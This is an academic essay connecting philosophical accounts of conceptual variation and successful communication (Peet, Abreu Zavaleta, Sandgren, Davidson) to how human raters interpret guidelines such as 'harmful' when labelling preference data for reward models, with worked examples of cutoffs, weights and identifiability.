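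A second experiment used a different kind of question. After 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, another 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The questions covered 105 adjectives for each of two animals or two politicians, and each was again asked twice. Self-consistency was 86%. The model yielded 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician, close to the earlier ranges. Marti and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two experiments' counts for individual words, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers in these ranges would typically score around 0.9 as well.

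### Different concepts or different opinions?

Nearly everyone in the second experiment agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich but disagreed about whether he is interesting. These disagreements may not be about the meaning of "seal" or "Trump". As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, people may instead have understood "interesting" differently. They may also have understood all the words the same way and had different opinions.

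This problem is especially clear with the politicians. "Joe Biden" refers to the same man whoever uses the name, and a voter who thinks he resembles Barack Obama can argue with one who thinks he resembles George W. Bush because both are talking about him. An externalist would compare these voters to Burge's patient and doctor. The first experiment has a similar problem with animals. One person may think a dolphin is more like a salmon because both live in the sea, and another may think it's more like a whale because both are mammals, yet both people could apply the word "dolphin" to the same animals.

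Marti and colleagues use "concept" to mean a pattern of judgements about similarity and features, and people can differ in that pattern without assigning any sentence different truth conditions. People in the same group might also assign different truth conditions, because their cutoffs could differ slightly in ways that none of the 36 questions would reveal. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute Variance, which concerns exact truth-conditional content. They do count against the more extreme idea that everyone's concepts are unique in ways that matter for everyday judgements, since, as the researchers point out, participants fell into groups and gave stable answers.

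The mixture of meaning and opinion is less of a drawback for rating work than for the philosophy of language. "Which of these two is more like a finch?" has much the same form as "which of these two responses is less harmful?", and a reward model also receives the answer without the reason for it. The experiments show that people can answer consistently and still disagree widely with others. But a developer can't use this design, or kappa, to determine whether raters understand the question differently or just have different views.

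### Comparing people's own definitions

Multiple-choice questions also restrict what people can express. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) describe a method that starts from people's own words. They asked 125 people to define nine things, including plants, flowers, board games and chess, by completing sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. They then converted each definition into a list of 768 numbers using a sentence encoder, a language model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.

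To compare two definitions, the researchers treated the lists as arrows and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of people, their measure of "sharedness" for a concept is

S = (1 + c) / 2

The similarity between different people's definitions of the same word ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Two texts whose vectors are at right angles would still score 0.5, so a score of 0.787 doesn't mean that people share 79% of the meaning of "plant". For comparison, definitions of a rose and a jacket score about 0.67 on average, while definitions of a rose and a flower score about 0.80. By this measure, two people's definitions of "plant" are slightly less alike than definitions of a rose and a flower.

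Durstewitz and Buehler also measured "idiosyncrasy", the share of the variation in distances between people that comes from some people's definitions being consistently far from everyone else's. It was between 65% and 73% for all nine concepts. They take this as evidence that individuals have stable personal understandings of concepts. The data don't show that these understandings are stable, because each person defined each concept only once, and an odd definition written in a hurry would look the same as an odd understanding. Some of the differences may also be in how people write, since four-fifths of the participants were not native English speakers, though all had to report advanced English.

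A further test suggests that the definitions reveal only a little about the individual. The researchers showed participants pairs of descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot, and asked which better matched their understanding of a plant. They predicted each choice from which description was closer to the person's own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Predictions based on another participant's definition were right 60.6% of the time.

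In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a companion paper under the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) applied the sharedness measure to an existing collection of word associations, in which people had written the first three words that came to mind. The analysis covered 7,619 words and more than 700,000 responses. Words for concrete things were more widely shared than words for abstract ones, but the correlation was only 0.17, so concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in sharedness. Differences in age correlated with differences in associations for some social and political words, including "ethnicity" and "education", at about 0.20 at most. Durstewitz presents these results as demonstrations of the method, not as findings in their own right.

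Durstewitz also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for its associations with 25 ethically sensitive words, 20 times each. For 22 of the words, the model's associations were closer to a typical person's than two people's were to each other. Associations near the average of a group are closer to the members' associations, on average, than those are to one another, so this result doesn't show that the model understands the words better than people do. The distances among the model's own answers also varied much less than those among people's answers. Research on conceptual diversity in language models examines this pattern more directly.

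None of these researchers asked people to apply "harmful" or "honest" under a written guideline. A good definition might make raters agree more about "harmful" than people do about "finch", but the word's abstractness might make them agree less. Murthy and colleagues found that people's colour associations varied more for abstract words, although two people can associate fairness with different colours and still agree about what is fair.

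### Expecting others to agree

Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess what share of people would agree with their answers, and these guesses may matter more for guidelines than the number of concepts. Participants guessed on average that about two-thirds would agree, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Even when almost nobody else gave their answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. The guesses rose reliably only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared. The rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45, so participants had some sense of which answers were more widely shared, but they were badly wrong about how many people shared them.

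Murthy and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their participants also rated how strongly they expected others to share their colour associations, and across words these ratings correlated with actual agreement at 0.88. The two results can be reconciled, because the correlation measures whether people know that "fairness" is more contested than "lemon", and they could know this and still overestimate agreement on both. Averaging over many people for each word also hides individual errors. A rater might therefore know that people interpret "harmful" differently and still assume, when judging a particular response, that most other raters would make the same choice.

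That assumption gives the rater no reason to ask for clarification. OpenAI's contractors could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, but this helps only with cases that a rater finds difficult. Suppose a user asks for help writing a scathing review of a named restaurant owner. One rater thinks that damage to someone's reputation is obviously harm, and another thinks that it obviously isn't. The case feels easy to both, so neither asks, and the conflicting labels go into the dataset. The guideline's author may also leave "harm" undefined because its meaning seems obvious.

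This is an inference from other tasks, since nobody in these experiments was rating responses for a developer. If it's right, a developer who relies on raters' questions to find the ambiguities in a guideline will miss many of the worst ones, and will have to give the same responses to several raters to find them. Raters would also need to see how others labelled those responses, so that they have a chance to adjust. In a second experiment by Murthy and colleagues, pairs of people used colours to tell each other which of four words they had in mind, and learned after each attempt whether they had succeeded. On the words with the most varied associations, their success rate rose from about 54% to 78% over six rounds.

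## How communication can succeed when content differs

Two Dutch speakers who disagree about whether the arm includes the hand can still talk about arms. In an example from Simpson, one of them mentions having had an arm in a cast. The listener, who thinks the arm ends at the wrist, may picture a cast that left the hand free. Although the two have different propositions in mind, the listener can reply sensibly and the conversation can continue.

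If this is successful communication, then success can't require identical content. But the requirement can't be so weak that plain misunderstandings count as successes. Philosophers have proposed several conditions between these extremes.

### Close enough

The obvious suggestion is that speaker and hearer need similar contents for communication to succeed. This fits relevance theory, since Sperber and Wilson accept that communication can succeed without an exact copy of the speaker's thought. Robyn Carston, another leading relevance theorist, requires only a relevantly similar thought. Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, discusses her example of a diner who says "This steak is raw". The diner usually means that the steak is too undercooked to eat, not that nobody has cooked it at all. The waiter has to work out how undercooked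 that is, and is unlikely to arrive at exactly the diner's idea.

Peet complains in *Knowledge-Yielding Communication* that a similarity requirement tells us little until someone says how similar the contents must be, and in what respects. Abreu Zavaleta has a more damaging objection. Suppose we number seven colours from 1 to 7. Anna calls colours 2 to 5 green, and John calls colours 3 to 6 green. Anna's new house is colour 4, and she tells John it is green. John knows which block she lives on but not the address, and the only other house there is colour 1, so he finds the right one. Now suppose Anna's house is colour 2 and the other house is colour 6. John goes to the colour 6 house, which is the wrong one. Anna and John's meanings for "green" are exactly as similar as before, so similarity alone can't explain why he found the house the first time.

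Peter Pagin's version of the similarity view seems to escape this objection. As Peet reports it, communication succeeds when the proposition the speaker intends and the one the hearer recovers could not easily have differed in truth value. If Anna's house is colour 4, both propositions are true, and they would still both be true if it were colour 3 or 5. If it is colour 2, hers is true and his is false. Similarity still matters on this view, because similar propositions seldom differ in truth value, but the facts determine whether a particular difference makes communication fail. Peet objects that two propositions can meet this condition even when the hearer arrived at the second by luck.

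### Agreement that isn't luck

The philosopher Brian Loar described the classic case of a listener identifying the right person by luck. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Smith then says "He is a stockbroker", meaning a man on television, but Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Neither realises that they are the same man. Jones thinks of the right person but has misunderstood Smith.

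Valente, in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, retells a similar story from Ray Buchanan. Smith, who is not allowed to speak or write on a religious holiday, draws a mountain to show that he would like to see a film called *Flat-top Mountain*. Jones takes the drawing for a cowboy hat, remembers that *Flat-top Mountain* is a cowboy film, and concludes that Smith wants to see it. Buchanan and Valente think communication succeeds only if the hearer reaches the right content by recognising what the speaker intended. This explains what goes wrong in both stories, but their criterion also requires identical truth conditions, so it would not count the conversation about the cast as successful.

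According to Peet, for communication to give a hearer knowledge, the speaker's and hearer's propositions can differ but must have the same truth value, and not by luck. Suppose Branden says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning over 1.8 metres, and Emily's cutoff is a minute fraction of a millimetre lower. Jordan is 1.98 metres tall, so Emily's belief is true and could not easily have been false. She has learned something from Branden even though she believes a slightly different proposition from the one he intended.

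The difference can also be much larger. Sam returns to a party that he and Marie are hosting and asks whether there is any beer left. Marie thinks he means the beer the two of them bought, and says no. Sam concludes that there is no beer at the party at all, which happens to be true because the guests' beer has run out too. He would have been right only by luck if Molly, a guest, had not been standing beside them. She has noticed that Sam and Marie may be talking about different beer, and she would have spoken up if any of the guests' beer had been left. Because of her, Sam could not easily have ended up with a false belief, and Peet concludes that he knows the beer has run out.

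Peet also considers what the hearer's interpretation would lead to in similar exchanges, because it isn't enough that the two propositions would have matched in truth value in similar circumstances. Suppose Pete confuses France with Poland. Sue tells him that Germany invaded France in the Second World War, and he comes to believe that Germany invaded Poland. Both propositions are true, and neither could easily have been false. But if Sue had told him that the Allies liberated France in 1944, the same confusion would have given him a false belief.

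Peet also rules out coincidences, including ones that could not easily have turned out differently. In an example from Tamar Lando, a boy's ball bounces off two balconies, each with a piano, and strikes the same note on both. We can explain why it hit each key, but nothing further explains why the notes were the same. Similarly, if we can explain a match between speaker and hearer only by giving unrelated reasons why each one's proposition is true, the hearer hasn't learned anything from the speaker.

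A hard case for this account is a demon that reads people's minds and rewires the hearer's brain whenever the two propositions would differ in truth value. The match is then neither lucky nor coincidental, but the hearer may end up believing something about the Great Barrier Reef when the speaker was talking about Barack Obama. Peet replies that the match must also come about in a normal way, and mentions several theories of what "normal" might mean without choosing one. This leaves the account incomplete, though the gap matters little for ordinary conversation. A more practical limitation is that Sam has still misunderstood Marie, even if he has learned something about the beer. Peet accepts that communication can succeed in other ways, and this account covers only the kind of success that gives the hearer knowledge.

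### When the speaker has no single proposition in mind

So far we have assumed that the speaker intends one definite proposition. Buchanan's beer example challenges this. Chet tells his friend Tim that every beer is in the bucket, but he may not have decided which beers he means, and he might be thinking of the bucket as the one in the backyard or the one next to the hot tub. Hodgson lists six such combinations and points out that Tim can understand Chet without thinking of any particular one.

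Chet can't sensibly intend Tim to recover exactly one of them either. Peet (2023), in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, explains this with two principles about intention. It's irrational to intend something if it would be irrational to believe you will succeed, and Chet has given Tim too little evidence to identify one proposition. You also can't intend something if you don't care whether it happens, and Chet doesn't care which of these propositions Tim thinks of.

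Buchanan concludes that what a speaker means is a type of proposition, a kind of template with limits on how the hearer may fill it in. Communication succeeds if the hearer comes up with any proposition of that type. Hodgson prefers to say that Chet means all the acceptable propositions at once, and that Tim understands him if he entertains at least one of them. On either view, Tim misunderstands if he thinks Chet is talking about every beer in Tibet.

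Peet's objection to Buchanan concerns texts that a group writes together. Some plane crash survivors on a desert island spell out "Everyone is stuck on this island" in rubbish on the beach. They obviously don't mean everyone in the world, but they never discussed whether they meant everyone who survived the crash, everyone who reached the life rafts or everyone in the area. Each survivor would accept a range of interpretations, and these ranges are extremely unlikely to be identical, so it is unclear which range belongs to the group.

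The set of acceptable interpretations of a group's message can't include everything that any member would accept. One eccentric survivor might accept the interpretation that every member of the British Parliament is stuck on the island, but a pilot who read the message that way would have misunderstood it. The set also can't be just the interpretations that all the members would accept. Suppose one robber plans to rob any business owned by Fat Tony, and the other plans to rob any local bank. If Fat Tony owns exactly one local bank, it doesn't follow that the pair already intends to rob it.

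Peet suggests that the group's members have partial intentions towards several propositions, much as someone with a fallen tree across the drive might prepare a crowbar, a chainsaw and a tow rope without being committed to using any of them. Peet then builds the group's intention from those partial intentions. This problem matters for rating because teams often write guidelines, and their members may never have discussed what they would each accept as "harmful".

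### Thinking about the same thing

Alexander Sandgren proposes explaining communication without comparing contents. He thinks the content of a belief has to reflect the believer's own perspective, including any mistakes, because that content guides what the person does. Two people's beliefs will therefore hardly ever have the same content, but they can still be about the same thing, and Sandgren thinks this is enough for communication.

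Sandgren explains what makes two beliefs about the same thing in terms of what each person would accept as being about it. Suppose John and Mary are both looking at a puppy. John thinks it looks like the philosopher Gottlob Frege, and Mary thinks it looks like Bertrand Russell. John would judge that any belief someone forms by looking at that puppy is about the same thing as his own. Mary's belief meets this condition, so the two beliefs are about the same puppy. Sandgren calls such conditions triangulation conditions, and a belief needs to meet only one of them.

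Simpson argues that this makes successful communication too easy. Suppose Spinoza believes that everything is identical to God, so he would accept a belief about anything as being about the same thing as his own. He tells Norm that cats are wonderful, but Norm mishears him and comes to believe that caps are wonderful. Norm's belief meets Spinoza's condition, and we can suppose that Spinoza's belief meets one of Norm's, so the theory implies that they have communicated successfully. Simpson also sees a regress. If my belief about a puppy is about that puppy because of a further belief of mine, we still need to explain what makes the further belief about anything.

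Simpson keeps the triangulation conditions but uses them to measure how similar two people's contents are. The more of these background beliefs a speaker and a hearer share, the more similar their contents are and the better they understand each other. The Dutch speakers disagree about the hand, but they agree that arms begin at the shoulder and agree on where arms are relative to the rest of the body, so the listener understands the remark about the cast. Norm shares none of Spinoza's beliefs about God, so the exchange about cats fails.

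This gives a better result than Sandgren's theory in the case of the cats and caps. But Simpson doesn't specify how many background beliefs people need to share or which ones count, though he suggests the latter may depend on the question under discussion. Abreu Zavaleta's example of the two houses raises another problem, because Anna and John could share nearly all their beliefs about green and John would still go to the wrong house if hers were colour 2. Simpson's account seems more plausible as a measure of how well people understand each other in general than as an explanation of why a particular exchange achieved its purpose.

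### Understanding part of what someone means

Davies (2021), in *Communicating in contextual ignorance*, argues that a hearer can identify parts of the proposition a sentence expresses even if the context doesn't reveal which proposition it is. Suppose Chet tells Tim that every beer is in the bucket. Chet means every beer they bought, but Tim takes him to mean every beer at the apartment, which includes the ones they bought. Tim has still learned that the beers they bought are in the bucket.

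Abreu Zavaleta thinks that "successful communication" covers several independent things, and describes three of them using the first version of the house example, in which Anna's house is colour 4:

- Anna gives John relevant information. He learns, for instance, that the house isn't red.
- They can have a real dispute about whether what she said is true. If John denies it and Anna shows him a photograph of the house, he can't reply that the house isn't green.
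- John can achieve his goal of finding the house, and it's no accident that he does.

If the house is colour 2, John still learns that it isn't red. But he doesn't call that colour green, so the photograph won't settle the dispute and he will go to the wrong house.

Abreu Zavaleta explains the differences using truthmakers, the states of affairs that make a proposition true, and falsitymakers, which make it false. One proposition relevantly entails another if every possible truthmaker of the first contains a truthmaker of the second, and the second doesn't introduce any new subject matter. Two people exchange relevant information when the propositions they associate with a sentence share a relevant entailment. Their dispute is about more than words when the same actual facts make both propositions true or make both false. If the house is colour 4, that fact makes both Anna's and John's propositions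 true, but if it is colour 2, that fact makes Anna's true and John's false.

For goals, the difference between the two propositions must make no practical difference. Roughly, given the facts and the goal, any way of doing what you should do if one is true must also be a way of doing what you should do if the other is true. If Anna's house is colour 4 and the other house is colour 1, going to the house whose colour is between 2 and 5 is the same action as going to the house whose colour is between 3 and 6. Abreu Zavaleta's later paper, *Partial understanding* (2023), also uses truthmakers to address mismatches in content.

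The condition for exchanging information is easy to meet. If Anna called only colours 1 to 3 green and John only colours 5 to 7, no colour would count as green for both of them, but both propositions would still rule out colour 4 and so share a relevant entailment. Abreu Zavaleta can reply that this is only one kind of success and that John would have little chance of finding the house. That reply is reasonable, but it means a developer shouldn't be satisfied to learn that a rater has got some relevant information from a guideline.

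### Looking for something that everyone shares

Abreu Zavaleta considers two other kinds of content that speaker and hearer might share, and rejects both as general explanations of communication.

The first comes from Robert Stalnaker. Suppose Anna and John hear a woman next door who must be either Carla or Xóchitl, and Anna says, "That is Xóchitl." If "that" refers to Xóchitl, the sentence says that Xóchitl is Xóchitl, which is trivial. If it refers to Carla, the sentence says that Carla is Xóchitl, which is impossible. Neither would be worth saying, but Anna has clearly said something informative. This table gives the truth value of the sentence when one situation determines its meaning (the rows) and we evaluate that meaning in another (the columns):

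| | Evaluated if it's Carla | Evaluated if it's Xóchitl |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning if it's Carla | false | false |
| Meaning if it's Xóchitl | true | true |

Stalnaker proposes that Anna communicates the proposition we get by reading the diagonal from top left to bottom right. This proposition is false if the woman is Carla and true if she is Xóchitl, which is what Anna wanted to tell John. Using this diagonal proposition as the content of an utterance is called diagonalisation.

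Someone could use the same method for "green". Anna and John disagree about what the word means, but both can recognise the diagonal proposition that the house has whatever property "green" expresses. However, this proposition contains almost no information. Suppose Carla thinks that "green" means "at least five metres tall". She too can recognise that Anna's house has whatever property "green" expresses, but she learns nothing about its colour. Even if she and Anna both know that the house is colour 4 and four metres tall, they can disagree about whether the diagonal proposition is true, but only because they disagree about what "green" means.

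A defender could reply that most hearers, unlike Carla, can combine the diagonal proposition with roughly correct beliefs about "green". But then those beliefs explain why communication succeeds, and the diagonal proposition adds very little to the explanation.

The other candidate is metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers tacitly bargain over how to use a word. If Anna and John both know exactly how tall Carla is, Anna might say "Carla is tall" to persuade John to adopt a lower standard for "tall". Justin Khoo's formal account of such cases represents the state of a conversation as a set of combinations, each pairing a way the world might be with a standard for words like "tall". A speaker who asserts that Carla is tall proposes keeping only the combinations in which she meets the standard. Anna and John can agree on which combinations those are even if they disagree about the right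 standard.

They can also agree about this and still badly misunderstand each other. Anna may mean that Carla is tall for a child, while John, who is recruiting for an amateur basketball team, takes her to mean that Carla is tall enough to play. The same thing happens with "here" if Anna is speaking by phone from her house and John is in a hotel room in Tokyo. For a word like "running", which doesn't seem to depend on context, the combinations would have to include different meanings of the word itself. Two people could then agree on every combination while one took "running" to mean moving quickly on foot and the other sneezing.

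Abreu Zavaleta accepts that metalinguistic negotiation may explain some disputes, and its defenders generally haven't offered it as a theory of all communication. If two members of a policy team agree on what a cruel joke would do to its target but argue about whether to call it "harmful", metalinguistic negotiation could well describe their argument. It doesn't explain how a rater understands the rest of the guideline.

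### Adjusting to the speaker

In a 1986 essay, Donald Davidson describes how hearers change their interpretations during a conversation. He discusses Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. People understand her although the words don't mean that in English. Davidson argues that a hearer starts with a "prior theory", a set of expectations about what this speaker's words will mean, and adjusts it to produce a "passing theory" that fits the present utterance. Communication succeeds if the hearer's passing theory is the one the speaker intended the hearer to use. The speaker and hearer don't need to have shared it beforehand, and they may never use it again.

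Davidson's account describes well how people cope with slips and unfamiliar habits of speech. But if the passing theories have to match exactly, it faces the same difficulty as the standard picture, since a hearer is no more likely to converge on exactly the speaker's cutoff for "heavy" than to start with it. If they need only match closely, we need the other accounts to say how closely. Davidson's main contribution to the problem of mismatch is the idea that agreement can improve during an exchange, as it did for the pairs in Murthy and colleagues' study, who learned to communicate words using colours.

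### A rater who draws the line elsewhere

None of these philosophers discusses raters, but we can apply their accounts to one. Suppose an author writes the guideline "do not help with harmful requests", and a rater has to mark which requests the assistant should have refused. Both rank requests in the same order on a scale of harm from 0 to 100, but the author draws the line at 70 and the rater at 72. A request for help finding where a former colleague lives scores 71, so the author would want the assistant to refuse, but the rater thinks it should have helped.

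An instruction is neither true nor false, but we can apply the accounts to the judgement that a particular request is harmful. They give different verdicts and suggest different things to measure:

| Condition for success | Has the guideline succeeded? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical content | No | Whether the two lines are exactly the same, which no finite set of labels can show |
| Similar content | Yes | The distance between the lines |
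| Same truth value, not by luck | Yes for clear cases, no at 71 | Whether labels match, and still match when the request changes slightly |
| Any meaning the author would accept | Yes, if the author would accept 72 | Which labels and definitions the author would accept |
| Thinking about the same thing | Yes | Whether author and rater are judging the same feature of the same request |
| Enough shared background beliefs | Probably | How far their reasons overlap |
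| No practical difference | Yes, except between the lines | How often they would act differently on actual requests, and at what cost |
| Matching passing theories | Not yet | Whether disagreement shrinks after feedback |

Pagin and Peet are both in the third row because they would differ only over lucky matches. Suppose a different rater takes "harmful" to mean "illegal". If every harmful request in a test batch is also illegal, the rater and the author will agree on the whole batch. But the rater will approve a request for a dangerously extreme fasting plan, which is legal. This is the same kind of mistake as Pete's confusion of France with Poland, and the agreement on the batch was lucky in the same way. To find the mistake, a developer would have to include requests on which plausible interpretations of "harmful" give different answers.

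The practical condition also explains why the same rater might do well on one project and badly on another. If two in every 1,000 requests fall between 70 and 72, the rater and the author will disagree on only those two, and the difference may not be worth correcting. If the developer has deliberately collected difficult requests and 200 in every 1,000 fall in that range, they will disagree on a fifth of the requests. The rater understands the guideline equally well in both cases. Only the requests have changed, as the colours of the houses did in the example of Anna and John.

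The conditions concerning truth values and practical differences seem the most useful for deciding whether a guideline is working, because they concern cases and consequences that a developer can check. The distance between the lines is harder to interpret on its own, since two points on the scale may matter a great deal or not at all. Under Buchanan's condition, it also matters whether the author would have minded the difference, which developers could easily overlook. If the author would be equally happy with a line at 70 or 72, the rater hasn't misunderstood anything, and correcting the rater would add precision that the guideline never had. A developer may still want all raters to use the same line for consistency, but that is a new decision and not part of what the author meant.

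### Questions and repair

Unlike readers of a written guideline, people in conversation can also correct misunderstandings as they arise, which linguists call repair. When Marie says there's no beer left, Sam can ask, "None at all, or none of ours?" and she can clarify immediately. The hearer doesn't have to suspect a problem, because what they say or do next often makes the misunderstanding obvious. If John knocks on the wrong door, he will soon find out that he and Anna use "green" differently.

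A rater often works from a fixed text and gets no reply. The rater's label goes into a dataset, and the guideline's author may never look at it. Even a rater who can ask questions may see no need to. In Davidson's terms, such a rater has a prior theory of what the author means by "harmful" but hardly any evidence for revising it into a passing theory. The author, meanwhile, writes once for dozens of people with different prior theories, and can't tailor the words to one listener or rephrase them when the listener looks puzzled, as a speaker can.

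The castaways' message is also a fixed text, and the pilot who reads it can't ask them what they mean by "everyone". But the pilot doesn't need to, since every sensible interpretation leads to sending help to the island. Many of a rater's decisions are like this. For example, almost any interpretation of "harmful" covers a request for help poisoning someone. Being unable to ask for clarification matters in the remaining cases, where sensible interpretations lead to different labels.

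A developer can restore some of the repair by having a reviewer check a sample of labels and discuss disagreements with the raters. The reviewer then has the role that Molly had with Sam and Marie. But Molly could help only because she realised that they might mean different things and knew whether there was any beer left. A reviewer who interprets "harmful" the same way as the rater will see nothing to correct, so the people who wrote the guideline have to do at least some of the checking.

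## What training requires raters to agree on

A reviewer who checks a rater's labels can compare only the choices, and the reward model is trained only on those choices. If two raters interpret "harmful" differently but would choose the same response from every pair, training on either rater's labels would produce the same reward model. Training therefore requires raters whose choices match, which is a weaker requirement than shared meaning. This conclusion is derived from the Bradley-Terry formula, not from experiments, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative. The requirement is still harder to meet than it looks, because the choices must also match on responses that no rater has seen yet.

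### When two readings are interchangeable

One rater may worry about injuries from medical advice, while another asks what a cautious doctor would forbid. If they make the same choice on every pair, replacing one with the other leaves the recorded choices unchanged, so the same training run produces the same reward model and then the same policy.

"Choose alike" has to include how often a rater picks each response, because the same rater may not always make the same choice. Suppose one rater would pick A over B 95% of the time and another would pick it 60% of the time. Both prefer A, but a reward model fitted to the first rater's choices would score A about 2.9 points above B, while one fitted to the second's would score it only 0.4 points above. The size of this gap affects the policy because reinforcement learning maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

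Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when such differences matter. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. Different reward functions can generate the same data, and no learner can tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂:

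f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and colleagues also prove that a person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options. Someone whose mistakes become more common as the options get closer in value, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, also reveals how far apart the options are. They stress that this requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow the formula exactly. Real raters' mistakes may not follow it, so the order of a reward model's scores is probably more trustworthy than the distances between them.

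Some disagreements between raters don't affect training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing the loss. Suppose one rater considers every possible answer to a question about knives somewhat harmful, and another considers none of them harmful, but they rank the answers identically. Their comparisons will be the same. The disagreement doesn't affect the policy either, since the policy only chooses among answers to the question it is given.

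### Different cutoffs

The same reasoning applies to raters who draw the line for "harmful" at different points. Suppose two raters rank responses identically, and the responses are spread evenly on a scale of harm from 0 to 1. With cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.71, the raters label 1% of responses differently, and with cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.70, they label 30% differently. But if the developer asks which of two responses is more harmful, they always agree, because both pick the one higher on the scale.

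So the effect of a difference in raters' cutoffs depends on the question they are asked. When developers train reward models on labels for single responses, such as toxicity labels, the cutoff affects the scores directly.

Comparisons can also depend on where each rater sets the cutoff for harm. Suppose the guideline tells raters to choose the more helpful response unless it is harmful, and that raters who consider both harmful pick the less harmful one. If helpfulness is unrelated to harm, raters with cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.71 choose differently on about 0.7% of random pairs, and raters with cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.70 on about 16.5%. When the comparison is between an answer and a refusal, a rater who prefers refusals to harmful answers, and safe answers to refusals, is in effect labelling the answer as harmful or safe. Two such raters' choices differ exactly as often as their labels would.

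### Different weights

A weighting difference can reverse a comparison even when the question asks only about order. Suppose response A gives careless advice about climbing without ropes, and response B mocks the user for being afraid of heights. Two raters agree on how much physical and emotional harm each response could do. The first gives physical harm a weight of 0.7 and emotional harm a weight of 0.3, and the second does the opposite:

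| | Physical harm | Emotional harm | Total with weights 0.7/0.3 | Total with weights 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The first rater considers A worse and the second considers B worse, so no adjustment to their cutoffs would make them agree. The reward model receives contradictory choices, and what it learns depends on how it combines them.

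The size of a difference in weights doesn't reliably predict whether raters will disagree about a given pair. The order of A and B flips when the weight on physical harm passes 5/9, or about 0.556. Raters with weights of 0.60 and 0.90 would agree that A is worse, but raters with weights of 0.55 and 0.56 would disagree.

The size of a difference in weights matters more over many pairs. If both kinds of harm vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, one response is worse in both respects in half of all pairs, so the weights don't affect which response is judged worse in those pairs. Across all pairs, the two raters in the table would disagree about 24% of the time, while raters with weights of 0.50/0.50 and 0.51/0.49 would disagree about 0.7% of the time. A small difference in weights can therefore cause little disagreement too, but asking for comparisons instead of labels won't remove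 the difference.

Real responses may involve more trade-offs than this. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored a model's responses with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. On two sets of conversations, the two reward models ranked pairs in the same order only about 26% of the time. For most of the other pairs, a rater's choice could depend on how much weight the rater gave to harmlessness and to helpfulness. Lee and colleagues also discuss a training method that labels each pair by a weighted sum of the two scores, and note that changing the weights can't change the labels unless the model already writes responses that differ in both harmlessness and helpfulness.

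### Whose choices have to match

Raters can agree and still all be wrong about the guideline. If every rater takes "harmful" to mean "illegal", they will agree perfectly, and the reward model won't learn to penalize a dangerous but legal fasting plan. Adding more raters or reward models doesn't correct a misreading they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging many reward models removes their independent errors, but that if the models share a bias, training converges on a policy suited to the biased average.

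Whether raters should agree depends on what the designers want from them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decisions should count even if the designers disagree.

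In the first role, raters should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne argues that measures of agreement are appropriate for this role and for raters who provide evidence about facts, but not for raters who represent a population's views or decide on its behalf. If half of a representative group gives more weight to humiliation than to bruises, the developer may have wanted to learn exactly that, and retraining the raters until they agree would destroy the information.

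A rater who works under a written guideline usually has the first role, at least in part, so the "matching choices" requirement means matching the choices the guideline's author would make. But the author can't make all those choices in advance, which is why raters are needed.

### Cases outside the training data

Any finite set of comparisons fits many readings, and those readings may imply different judgments of the next response. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences would make sense for someone who values affordability or for someone who favours things associated with America. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values.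 They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the preferences.

The first model's answers then favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Both models received the same cheese data, so that data can't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues call this a toy example. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments with other documents about aligned and misaligned AI. The effects of those documents tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and they didn't carry over to more realistic tests. These results are a reason to doubt that explanatory documents will reliably determine how a model generalises, but they don't make the cheese preferences any less ambiguous.

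Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a reward function learned from any of a broad class of data sources can fit all the data from one environment and still take practically any value where a second environment behaves differently. The proof lets reward functions depend on the outcome of an action and vary arbitrarily. A neural network is unlikely to generalise so wildly, but how it generalises comes partly from its earlier training rather than from the raters.

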